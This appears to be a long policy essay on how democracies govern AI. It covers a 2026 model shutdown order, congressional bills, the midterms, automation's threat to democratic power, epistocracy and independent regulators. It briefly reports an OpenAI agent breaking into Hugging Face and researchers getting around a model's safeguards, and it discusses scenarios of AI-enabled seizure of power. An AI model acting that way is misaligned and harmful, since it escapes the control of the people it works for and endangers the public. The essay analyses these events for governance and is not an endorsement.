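4. In early August, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but it did not publish it.

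Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare. He explains why more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress. The government now decides what standard a powerful model must meet, who can use it early and when the public gets it, which are the decisions a licensing authority makes. Companies are formally free to refuse, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic.

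One shutdown and one delayed launch are only two cases, and OpenAI said it had agreed to the government's request. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news", which suggests he would not have chosen it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion as Conner in June, so the criticism extends beyond Trump's opponents.

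The 12 June order is the best evidence that a democracy can act quickly on AI. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the order followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The government lifted the restrictions on 1 July after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate on future models.

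But it is much harder to tell whether the order was a good decision. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the danger, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The government never published its evidence. It was already fighting Anthropic over military contracts, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the order might have been a way of hurting the company.

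The legal tool was a poor fit too. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department probably used its power to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. The department normally uses this power for sales to particular buyers, such as Chinese firms that may be involved in weapons programmes. This time, the licence requirement covered every foreigner, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

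The secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct, because voters and Congress can't judge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. It also makes favouritism easy to hide. Conner imagines an administration giving one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing it to the other. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory system that had no basis in statute, but an informal system gives them much less to block.

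As a remedy, the Atlantic Council proposes a law for emergencies. The government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, send it to congressional committees within 48 hours, and renew the order after 30 days or let it lapse. The time limit would have made no difference to Anthropic, whose models were back in 19 days, but the written finding would have let Congress check whether the danger was real.

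### Congress after the Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agent had done it (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The same day, a senator introduced a bill to create a testing framework for advanced models. Two days later, House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, and the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside reviews of their safety practices.

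The FRONTIER Act came just a week after the incident but was only partly a response to it. The bill came from a 269-page draft that two representatives, a Republican and a Democrat, had published on 4 June. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* praises the seven weeks between draft and bill as fast for Congress on any subject.

After that, Congress slowed down. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the bills made from the rest of the draft had reached the House floor by mid-September. Jay Obernolte, the draft's Republican co-author, called it "a frustratingly slow process".

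Warnings grew much stronger in September. An Anthropic researcher resigned and wrote that AI could kill everyone within a decade. On 12 September, Amodei called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. The Speaker of the House said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed, and Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) noted that the House had one week left in session before the midterm elections.

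Trump answered with an agreement instead of a law. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and board-level oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the year and to convene their oversight committees by 31 January 2027.

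### What voters want, and what they know

American voters want more restraint on AI than they have been getting. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an earlier Annenberg survey in which 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans.

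Congress has nevertheless not passed a law requiring AI companies to guard against catastrophe. Voters helped create this apparent gap between public opinion and policy. Trump won the 2024 election after promising to repeal President Biden's order on AI safety. Few people based their vote on AI that year, so politicians could ignore public opinion on it at little risk, much as British ministers could on immigration in 2019.

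Voters' knowledge of AI is patchy. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey, only 30% of Americans correctly identified all six everyday uses of AI on a list. Misunderstanding how chatbots work matters more. In a 2025 survey for the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, 45% of Americans thought ChatGPT looks up the exact answer to a question in a database. Developers actually train their models, so they can't fix a dangerous answer by deleting it from a database. They also can't fully predict how the models will behave, which is much of the reason for testing them.

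These mistakes could as easily make voters too relaxed as too frightened. Either way, they limit what a government can learn from polls. A poll can show that people want AI to slow down, but not which models need testing or what a good test would be.

### Data centres and the midterms

Two networks of political groups fought over AI in the November 2026 midterms. Leading the Future opposes strict regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First supports regulation. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's advocacy arm, so AI money funded much of both sides.

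The side favouring regulation spent more, $44.4 million against $27.9 million, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026). Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, still lost a Democratic primary for Congress in New York, although his allies outspent the industry groups opposing him by $19 million to $8 million. Most of the spending came in the primaries. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) cites an analysis that found only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

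Technology investors spent far more on ordinary party politics. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) counts about $224 million from Elon Musk for Republicans in Texas and $116 million from Andreessen and Horowitz, mostly for Republicans. Republicans still lost nearly every statewide race in Texas, and Democrats won both houses of Congress.

It is unclear whether this was a vote for AI safety. ynet cites exit polls in which 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a decisive or central factor in their choice, but that figure is hard to interpret because it combines AI with data centres, which many people blame for higher electricity bills. HR NEWS says that polls before the election did not put AI high among the issues deciding people's votes. ynet also says that four Republican districts targeted by safety groups went to the Democrats, but Democrats were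 winning almost everywhere.

Data centres were probably the more powerful issue. ynet reports that no Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned them between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in this election cycle. Voters approved most of the local measures to restrict them. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) reports that 21 of those measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules.

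People who live near data centres bear the noise, while most of the customers live elsewhere. Local restrictions can protect these residents, but companies can build in another county or country, and the models they train there will be no safer. The federal government responded to complaints about electricity with another promise from industry. In March, seven companies pledged to pay for the power their data centres need, but MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* notes that the pledge has no legal force.

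Even so, voters who are angry mainly about data centres may help to produce sensible safety laws. The groups that campaigned for regulation talked about jobs, children and local data centres more than about extinction, and some of the politicians they helped to elect will now vote on tests for advanced models.

### What each response achieved

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that were under consideration by early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although the House had voted nineteen months earlier to suspend state AI laws for ten years.

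- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. It relies on independent organisations to examine companies and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act also uses independent organisations, but a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. In effect, it would put the administration's informal licensing into law.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for harm their models unintentionally do to others. The regulator could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research.

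The SAFE AI Act is the strongest bill and the only one with a Republican backer, but most of it would not take effect until 18 months after passage, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. The length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow about 23-fold in those 18 months if it doubled every four months.

Although the midterms changed the majority in Congress, passage is far from certain. Trump has called the danger a hoax, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* points out that he can veto bills until January 2029. It adds that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and that Democrats disagree about licensing and liability.

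The dates show a pattern in how governments have responded:

| Event | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT released, November 2022 | China's rules on generative AI in force, August 2023 | 8 months |
| | California's SB 53 in force, January 2026 | 37 months |
| | EU can enforce its rules on general-purpose models, August 2026 | 44 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview announced, April 2026 | Voluntary testing order, 2 June | About 2 months |
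| Hugging Face discloses the break-in, 16 July 2026 | FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills introduced, 23 July | 7 days |
| | Federal law | None after 20 weeks |
| AI leaders call for a slowdown, 12 September 2026 | Voluntary accord, 29 September | 17 days |

The fast democratic responses in the table were voluntary or only proposed, while the binding ones took more than three years. The 12 June order was fast and binding, but it was secret and was not based on clear rules.

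Measuring legislators' response time from ChatGPT's release is somewhat unfair, since an early chatbot was hardly an emergency. Once California's legislature took up SB 53, it passed the bill in only about nine months. A defender of democracy can also say that all these governments started regulating before AI had caused a catastrophe, and that public concern has visibly changed what politicians propose. Acting early is an achievement, because politicians usually get little credit for prevention.

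Democratic governance of AI may still be too slow. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, warned in November that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams. But elected governments aren't to blame for all of the delay. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that about 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI research. Their statement says the technical and governance tools for this don't yet exist, so even a government that wanted to slow AI down now would have trouble enforcing a slowdown.

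But governments could prepare for emergencies now. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary halt a dangerous model almost immediately, without waiting for the other rules to take effect. With the Atlantic Council's written findings and time limits, such a power could be nearly as fast as the June order and much easier for voters and courts to check.

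## Whether citizens keep their power when AI does the work

Voters and courts can restrain a government only if it has some reason to obey them. Critics such as Caplan and Brennan mostly take that reason for granted, and fear that governments will do what badly informed voters ask. Some writers on AI fear instead that governments will stop doing what voters ask. In their view, democracy depended on rulers needing ordinary people to work, pay taxes and fight, and fearing what those people might do if ignored, rather than on voters being wise. If machines did the work and the fighting, even a very well-informed electorate could lose its power.

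### Why the rich gave the poor the vote

Britain's elite widened the right to vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and most other Western countries made similar changes around the same time. This is puzzling, because poorer voters had an obvious interest in taxing the rich. British taxes did rise, from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites extended the vote anyway to avoid a revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, gave much the same reason.

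The elite could have tried to keep power by buying off the poor. An invented example, loosely based on the simpler model in Acemoglu's *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2026), shows why that might not have worked. Suppose a country has 10 rich people and 90 poor people, who together produce $9 million a year. The rich get 60% of it, or $540,000 each, and the poor get $40,000 each.

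1. A revolt would succeed but destroy half the economy. The poor would share the remaining $4.5 million, or $50,000 each, so they would gain $10,000 a year. (In general, revolt pays if the rich's share of income is larger than the share of output that the revolt destroys.)
2. The poor get a chance to revolt only once every ten years, perhaps because they are rarely well organised. Over those ten years, a revolt is worth $100,000 to each of them.
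3. The rich promise to share their income. But everyone knows that they will stop paying once the danger has passed, so the poor can count on only one year's payment. Even if the rich gave away everything they earned that year, it would come to just $60,000 for each poor person.
4. The rich therefore offer the vote. The poor are now the majority and take a quarter of the rich's income every year, which raises their own incomes to $55,000. They stop there because higher taxes would damage the economy. The rich keep $405,000 each instead of losing everything.

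The vote turns temporary power into lasting power if it is hard to take back. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that it is. They acknowledge that coups happen, but think it is difficult to exclude people once they have the vote and have formed parties.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, if the poor could revolt every year, the rich would have to pay them every year, so the poor could believe a promise of future payments without getting the vote. They suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, responded with a welfare state.

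*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), however, argues that fear of revolt may not have been the main reason for democracy. Von Knebel notes that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. That is weak evidence, since a general strike doesn't need guns. His other explanations are more persuasive. Governments needed mass armies, and most European laws on universal suffrage came around major wars. Employers also needed educated workers. Which reason mattered most is less important for the future, because AI could remove all three.

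Values probably played a part too. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing beliefs and rivalries within the elite helped to extend the vote, especially to women. That is a big exception, since women are half the electorate, and it gives some hope that a belief in equality could protect the vote even after rulers stop needing people.

### When a revolt would probably fail

Revolts always succeed in the original model. Suppose instead that they can fail, and that failed rebels end up with $20,000 a year. The table shows the cheapest way for the rich to prevent a revolt if the poor care only about their average income.

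| Chance of success | Average yearly income from revolting | Gain or loss over ten years | What the rich must offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50,000 | $100,000 gain | The vote |
| 80% | $44,000 | $40,000 gain | One payment of $40,000 each |
| 50% | $35,000 | $50,000 loss | Nothing |

As a revolt becomes less likely to succeed, the vote is the first concession the rich can stop offering. They need to offer it only if a revolt has more than about an 87% chance of success. Between 67% and 87%, a single payment is enough, and below 67% they can safely offer nothing.

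One way AI can make protest less likely to succeed is through surveillance. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites research which found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology and had less unrest afterwards.

But AI could also make people more desperate. If the poor's income fell from $40,000 to $10,000, and failed rebels ended up with $5,000, a revolt would be worth trying if its chance of success were better than one in nine. So mass unemployment could make revolts more likely even as automated policing made them harder to win.

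In existing democracies, citizens already have the vote, so the question becomes whether the rich would gain by ending elections. In the example, democracy costs the rich $1.35 million a year in tax. If ending elections would set off strikes and mutinies that cost them $2 million a year, they would be better off keeping elections. If machines ran the factories and the police, and that cost fell to $200,000 a year, they would profit from a coup.

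### Once rulers stop needing people

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel applied this reasoning to automation in his 2021 essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* Dictatorships ran nearly all states for about five thousand years, and democracy has been common for only about two hundred. Garfinkel thinks industrialisation helped democracy spread. A car factory is harder to seize and divide than a large estate, so the rich had less to fear from poor voters. They also stood to gain more from educated workers and faced a greater threat from crowds in cities.

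Under full automation, strikes would achieve nothing, machines could suppress protests, and the rich would no longer profit from educating the poor. People living on welfare might also demand more redistribution than people with jobs do. Garfinkel sees the present, between industrialisation and automation, as a period that happens to suit democracy. He would bet against democracy in the long run, but he warns that theories about its rise are very hard to confirm.

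*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that humans could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their work, without anyone planning it. Each company automates because AI is cheaper. The state then taxes AI profits instead of wages, and has less reason to represent its citizens. AI companies use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which makes them wealthier still.

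David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He expects jobless people to have more time for politics, which could make things worse for them. If 30% or 40% of the population could spend all day blocking roads, even a well-meaning government might restrict protest to keep the country running. Any party that took power would face the same pressure. Duvenaud admits that he has no decisive argument that humans would end up with nothing, and that keeping them comfortable might cost little in a very rich machine economy.

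*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that this is not really a separate danger. If AI systems obey their owners, the owners keep their power and only everyone else loses it. If all humans lose power, it is probably because the systems don't do what people want. This seems mostly right, but it isn't very comforting about democracy, because citizens would lose their say in either case.

Carvalho argues that people who own capable robots might not need anyone else. Even a feudal lord who treated his peasants badly needed them to grow his food, and he dealt with his steward, butcher and blacksmith every day. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make household robots, which then grow the family's food and make its clothes. The family no longer sells cars, buys food or pays wages, so the state has no transactions to tax. The family also has no selfish reason to support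 a basic income for everyone else.

Carvalho presents this as an unlikely catastrophe, not a forecast. The scenario also leaves out the possibility that people the rich no longer employed could work for one another, since they would still have skills and needs. They would be in much deeper trouble if the rich also took the land and energy they needed for that work.

### States that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money without relying on their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and the usual examples are oil exporters. Suppose one government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages and another gets 5%, with oil providing most of the rest. If a tenth of workers go on strike, the first loses 8% of its revenue, while the second loses only 0.5% and can ignore the strikers.

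*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, argues that states living on AI profits would have the same problem. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman spend a lot of oil money on their citizens, so the paper is wrong to list them with Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Saudis pay no personal income tax, and many have secure government jobs, but they can't vote out the king. A population living on AI wealth might likewise be comfortable but powerless, and its rulers could later decide to spend the money on something else.

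Oil wealth doesn't always weaken democracy. Venezuela held competitive elections for about forty years while depending on oil. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that greater reliance on oil had not generally made them less democratic. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. Today's democracies would be in roughly the same position, because they would already be democracies when wealth from AI arrived.

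### Whether voters would tax the machines

Goldstein and Salib think the pessimists forget what voters would do. People who lose their jobs can still vote, and if AI replaced most workers, those demanding redistribution would be a majority. Redistribution would also keep the economy serving humans, because companies sell to whoever has money, and people with a generous state income would still be the main customers.

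They also reject the comparison with oil. The economist Hazem Beblawi, who developed the idea of the rentier state in 1987, applied it to income that comes from abroad and takes only a few people to collect. Gulf governments also own their oil, so they don't have to tax anybody to get the money. If private citizens owned the AI systems, the government would depend on their taxes, and these owners could threaten to stop production, much as workers can strike today.

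Ownership of AI can change too. If the state gave ordinary people a large share of AI profits, many could buy AI systems or shares in AI companies, and the government would then depend on more of its citizens. Even if one private company owned all the AI, Goldstein and Salib think a democracy could easily seize or heavily regulate it, because most voters would benefit.

They also doubt that human work will become worthless. Suppose an AI system could earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs or $100 an hour keeping accounts. If there are too few AI systems to do both, its owner should use it for drugs and pay a human to keep the accounts. This protects wages only while computing power is scarce and there is enough valuable work to occupy the AI. This protection could fail if AI systems and humans compete for something people need to live, such as energy or land.

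The reply is strong against the claim that taxing AI is just like owning an oil field, but some of its other parts are weaker. If a hundred people own the AI systems, a threat to stop production gives power to them, not to the unemployed. Voters also don't always get the redistribution they might be expected to want. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found that democracy does not uniformly reduce after-tax inequality. Still, no democracy in their data had a majority whose jobs machines had taken, and voters in that position would probably push much harder for redistribution.

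The reply also works best in countries that have AI companies. French or Kenyan voters can't seize a company in California. Carvalho explains how such a company could avoid much of the tax in those voters' countries by putting its intellectual property in a tax haven and charging its local branches to use it. France and Kenya would lose taxes on wages without gaining much from taxes on AI.

*Position* urges governments to pass AI taxes now, before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. That may be sensible, but a later government could repeal the tax. The poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model refused to believe a similar promise. Citizens can rely on the tax only as far as they can rely on elections to protect it.

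### Whether elections would still bind

Everything Goldstein and Salib expect voters to do depends on the losers of an election obeying the winners. If a new government orders an AI company to hand over half its profits, somebody must be able to make the company pay. In a 2026 essay, Michael Dickens argues that superintelligent AI would probably remove that ability, even if the AI did exactly what its controllers wanted. He imagines that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first such system and the head of the project decides to seize power. The AI could defeat the army if the president sent it, and the project's head could ignore any law Congress passed.

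Dickens sees two ways democracy might survive. AI might progress slowly and spread widely, so that no one group gets far ahead, although spreading it would also help people who want to misuse it. Or developers might build an AI that refuses to help anyone end democracy, under laws that let outsiders check how they trained it. This second approach would make democracy depend on the AI's values, and nobody yet knows how to write or enforce such laws.

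His scenario requires one group to get far enough ahead to defeat everyone else. Goldstein and Salib point out that no institution in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance, and that elections and separated powers exist partly to prevent it. They think rulers might still have to fear their subjects, because technology could make powerful weapons cheap, or because AI soldiers might have goals of their own. But cheap weapons would threaten everyone, and AI soldiers that might disobey a dictator might also disobey an elected government.

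Human soldiers can hold back when a leader gives them orders, and replacing them with machines built to obey him would remove that check on his power. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of them were slow to carry out their orders, and lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law in less than three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who did their duties half-heartedly.

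Elections could also continue while giving citizens less power. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that still needs majority approval but can use AI to change people's opinions cheaply. To pass a policy that 80% of voters oppose, the elite has to change the minds of more than 30% of the electorate, but if only 51% oppose it, 2% is enough. An elite that doesn't know what it will want next year therefore gains from keeping the public evenly divided, and it divides people faster when persuasion is cheaper. Competition between two elites can reverse this, so the result is partly a reason to prevent any one group from controlling the most persuasive AI.

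### Wages, ownership and command

Labour's share of national income is the easiest sign to track. Income and payroll taxes still provide more than four fifths of US federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. If labour's share fell steeply and stayed low while the economy grew, the government would be losing one of its reasons to care about workers. A short spell of high unemployment would be much weaker evidence of this.

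How elected governments respond to job losses would be better evidence. If AI took a tenth of a country's jobs and parliament then taxed AI profits to support those workers, that would be strong evidence for Goldstein and Salib's prediction. If parliament had still done nothing after two elections, their reply would be much harder to defend. Researchers should look at who controls AI companies as well as who owns the shares, because a pension fund can pay millions of people a dividend without giving them any say in how the companies are run.

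Command of automated forces matters most, because it determines whether the other protections hold. The danger depends on how many people would have to cooperate to carry out an illegal order. If the order still requires thousands of soldiers and police, elections are fairly safe even if wages fall a long way. If a president and a dozen officials could carry it out with a fleet of drones, a high labour share of income would be little protection. Legislators could check this before anyone attempts a coup by finding out who can give the machines orders, who can stop them, and whether the machines would refuse to arrest members of parliament.

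## Giving voters less say, or a different kind of say

Knowing who commands AI systems would help protect elections, but it wouldn't make voters better informed or legislatures faster. Some reformers would therefore give more power to people who know more, or to officials whom voters can't easily punish. Others would keep ordinary people in charge but change their role, for example by having them serve as jurors do, or by having them choose goals and using betting markets to select policies that meet those goals.

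### More votes for people who know more

Epistocracy gives more political power to people with more political knowledge. Mill thought everyone should have a share of power, but not an equal one. In 1859 he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, and five or six for a lawyer or doctor. Britain gave many university graduates a second vote until a 1948 law abolished it. But in 1945 the universities elected only 12 of 640 members of parliament, too few to show whether educated voters choose better governments.

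Brennan has described a different system, in which a council of people who had passed a demanding exam could strike down laws but not make them. This extra veto point might stop some foolish laws, but it is an odd remedy for a country that builds too few homes or regulates AI too slowly.

His more original proposal is enlightened preference voting, which Brennan (2016) also calls a "simulated oracle". It has four steps:

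1. Everyone votes, and can also say which policies they support.
2. Everyone takes a test of basic political facts, such as which party controls Congress, and gives their demographic details.
3. Statisticians estimate how opinions vary with test scores among people who are otherwise similar.
4. They calculate how the same population would have voted if everyone had scored highly, and the government acts on that result.

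Caplan explains on the economics blog Econlib (2008) that the estimate can allow for knowledge affecting groups differently. For example, knowledge might make rich people more favourable to markets and poor people more favourable to government.

Suppose a town of 1,000 voters is deciding whether to raise a tax to pay for a tram.

| Group | Voters | Support for the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants with low scores | 480 | 40% |
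| Tenants with high scores | 120 | 70% |
| Homeowners with low scores | 200 | 20% |
| Homeowners with high scores | 200 | 40% |

In an ordinary vote, the tax gets about 40% and loses. If only high scorers could vote, it would win with 51%. Enlightened preference voting assumes that all 600 tenants would vote like the well-informed tenants and all 400 homeowners like the well-informed homeowners, so the tax wins with 58%. The last two results differ because homeowners are 40% of the town but 63% of its high scorers.

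No country has governed itself this way, although Brennan would like to see a trial in Denmark or New Hampshire. The philosopher Ahlstrom-Vij defends a similar filter because it deals with voters' ignorance without taking away anyone's vote. The method does formally keep universal suffrage, but in the example, 60% of the town voted against a tax that the town must now pay because of a statistical estimate. Losers accept election results partly because they can count the votes, and they might be much less willing to accept the result of a regression.

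Estlund's best-known objection to epistocracy is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more about diet than most patients do, but can't order them to eat vegetables. Brennan replies that he only wants to keep incompetent people out of power, an answer Caplan called clever in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. It is a good answer for a system that excludes people, but enlightened preference voting needs a further defense, because somebody must choose the questions and the statistical model, and those choices could decide a close election. States in the American South used literacy tests for decades to stop Black people from voting. Brennan has suggested letting randomly chosen citizens write the questions, which would help, though few of them could check the statistics.

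Estlund also raises the demographic objection, that knowledgeable people may share biases nobody has identified. Enlightened preference voting partly addresses this by correcting for income, race and other recorded characteristics, but it can't correct for unrecorded ones. People who score well on political quizzes may enjoy politics more than others do, for example, and if Achen and Bartels are right, they have also absorbed more of their party's opinions. An estimate based on their views could overstate how partisan the whole public would become if it learned more.

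Ingham and Wiens generalise the point in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, arguing that choosing voters by their observed competence will often produce a biased electorate. The problem is related to the correlated errors that weaken Condorcet's theorem. A hundred well-informed people with similar lives may be less reliable together than a more mixed group whose members each know a little less.

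Supporters of epistocracy can reply that ordinary electorates are biased too. Steingrüber and Baum make this point about choosing an AI's values. They argue that critics of relying on experts need to estimate how biased the experts are and then show that the public does better. That seems right, but nobody has made that comparison for enlightened preference voting.

### Officials whom voters can't sack

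In *10% Less Democracy*, the economist Jones makes a more modest proposal. He accepts that some democracy is extremely valuable, since it prevents famines and makes governments less likely to kill their own citizens. But he thinks that a moderate amount provides most of these benefits, and that the richest democracies have more than is best. When Jones worked in the US Senate, he noticed that politicians became less brave as elections approached. He therefore wants longer terms, more appointed judges and more decisions made by independent agencies. He would even consider giving a few seats in the upper house to people who own government bonds, because they care whether the country can pay its debts decades from now.

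In his Econlib review of Jones's *10% Less Democracy*, Caplan points out that Jones finds cross-country studies of democracy and growth a "muddle" and prefers to look at specific institutions. Acemoglu's finding that democracy raises growth doesn't refute Jones, because a dictatorship that starts holding elections is making a much bigger change than a democracy that lengthens its senators' terms. Ordinary democracy already includes appointed agencies, so Jones is arguing about how many there should be.

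Central banks are his best example. A government that has promised low inflation can still gain popularity before an election by cutting interest rates, which creates jobs for a while and raises prices later. Expecting this, workers demand higher wages and businesses raise prices in advance, and the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. A central banker who can't easily be fired has less reason to break the promise.

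Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, tested this with the central banking laws of 155 countries between 1972 and 2023. They scored each law by how independent it made the central bank, then estimated what happened to inflation after countries changed their laws. If a rich country moved from the least independent quarter of the range to the most independent, its annual inflation would eventually fall by about 3.7 percentage points, compared with about 10.3 points in a developing country.

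The evidence has weaknesses. The scores measure legal independence, but a president may still be able to bully a central bank that is independent on paper. Voters who hate inflation might demand both an independent bank and low inflation, in which case the bank would get credit for what voters wanted anyway. Also, 327 of the 348 reforms that increased independence came after 1989, when inflation was falling in much of the world. Athanasopoulos and his colleagues use methods meant to address some of these problems, but they also cite a 2020 review that found no consensus. Independence probably reduces inflation, though by an uncertain amount.

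Jones admits the evidence is more mixed for electricity and telecoms regulators. He finds no strong case for electing them, but there may be little to gain from appointing them either. An AI regulator would be more like them than like a central bank.

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposes a useful set of tests for deciding what to delegate. He argues that expertise alone doesn't justify delegation, because experts can advise publicly and let a politician decide. In his view, lawmakers should insulate an agency from politics only if the public broadly agrees on its purpose, politicians can't credibly commit to that purpose themselves, and the agency won't have to make big choices about values or who gets what. Lawmakers should also give the agency a clear objective that outsiders can monitor. He adds in The Regulatory Review's *Reining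 in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that only politics can settle which choices count as political.

Preventing AI catastrophes passes some of these tests. Almost everyone agrees on the purpose, and a politician might be tempted to approve a risky model to please a donor or stay ahead of China. An agency that dealt only with preventing catastrophes could also let elected politicians decide how jobs and profits are distributed.

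It would be hard to give an AI regulator an objective as clear as a central bank's. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, so anyone can see that a central bank aiming for 2% has missed if inflation reaches 6%. But nobody can observe the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. An agency that approved ten AI models, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, would probably have the same perfect record as a far more careful agency.

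Tucker found a similar fault in bank supervision. Supervisors say they can't publish what they know about a bank's health, so legislators can't judge their work until a bank fails. He calls this a "trust us" regime, and proposes that politicians decide how severe a shock the financial system must survive. An AI law could likewise specify which attacks a model's safeguards must withstand, and outsiders could check whether they do without waiting for a disaster.

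### An aviation regulator for AI

Amodei wants government to treat powerful AI models like aeroplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground until they meet its safety standards. The framework Anthropic (2026) published alongside his essay is more tentative. It would cover companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. These companies would have to hire independent evaluators within six months of the law passing. Anthropic thinks there should also be some way to block dangerous models, but it offers a range of options and says lawmakers could start with a lighter version.

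OpenAI's plan is weaker on this point because its evaluator couldn't block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute adds that most of what would make the plan work doesn't exist yet.

The comparison with aviation is useful but imperfect. Airlines make tens of thousands of flights a day, so regulators can learn from minor faults long before most of them cause a crash. Regulators can also grow too close to the companies they inspect. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA was then slower than most other countries' regulators to ground the plane.

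The FAA isn't independent in the way a central bank is, either. Under the statute reproduced by FindLaw, it is part of the Department of Transportation. The president appoints its head for five years, and that person reports to the transport secretary. A president could therefore pressure an AI regulator built the same way.

Congress could once have made it harder to fire the regulators. But on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that officials who exercise the president's executive power must be removable at will, overruling a 1935 precedent. The case arose after President Trump fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving any of the reasons the law required. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), executive power includes making binding rules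 for private companies and suing them on the government's behalf. An AI regulator would almost certainly do both.

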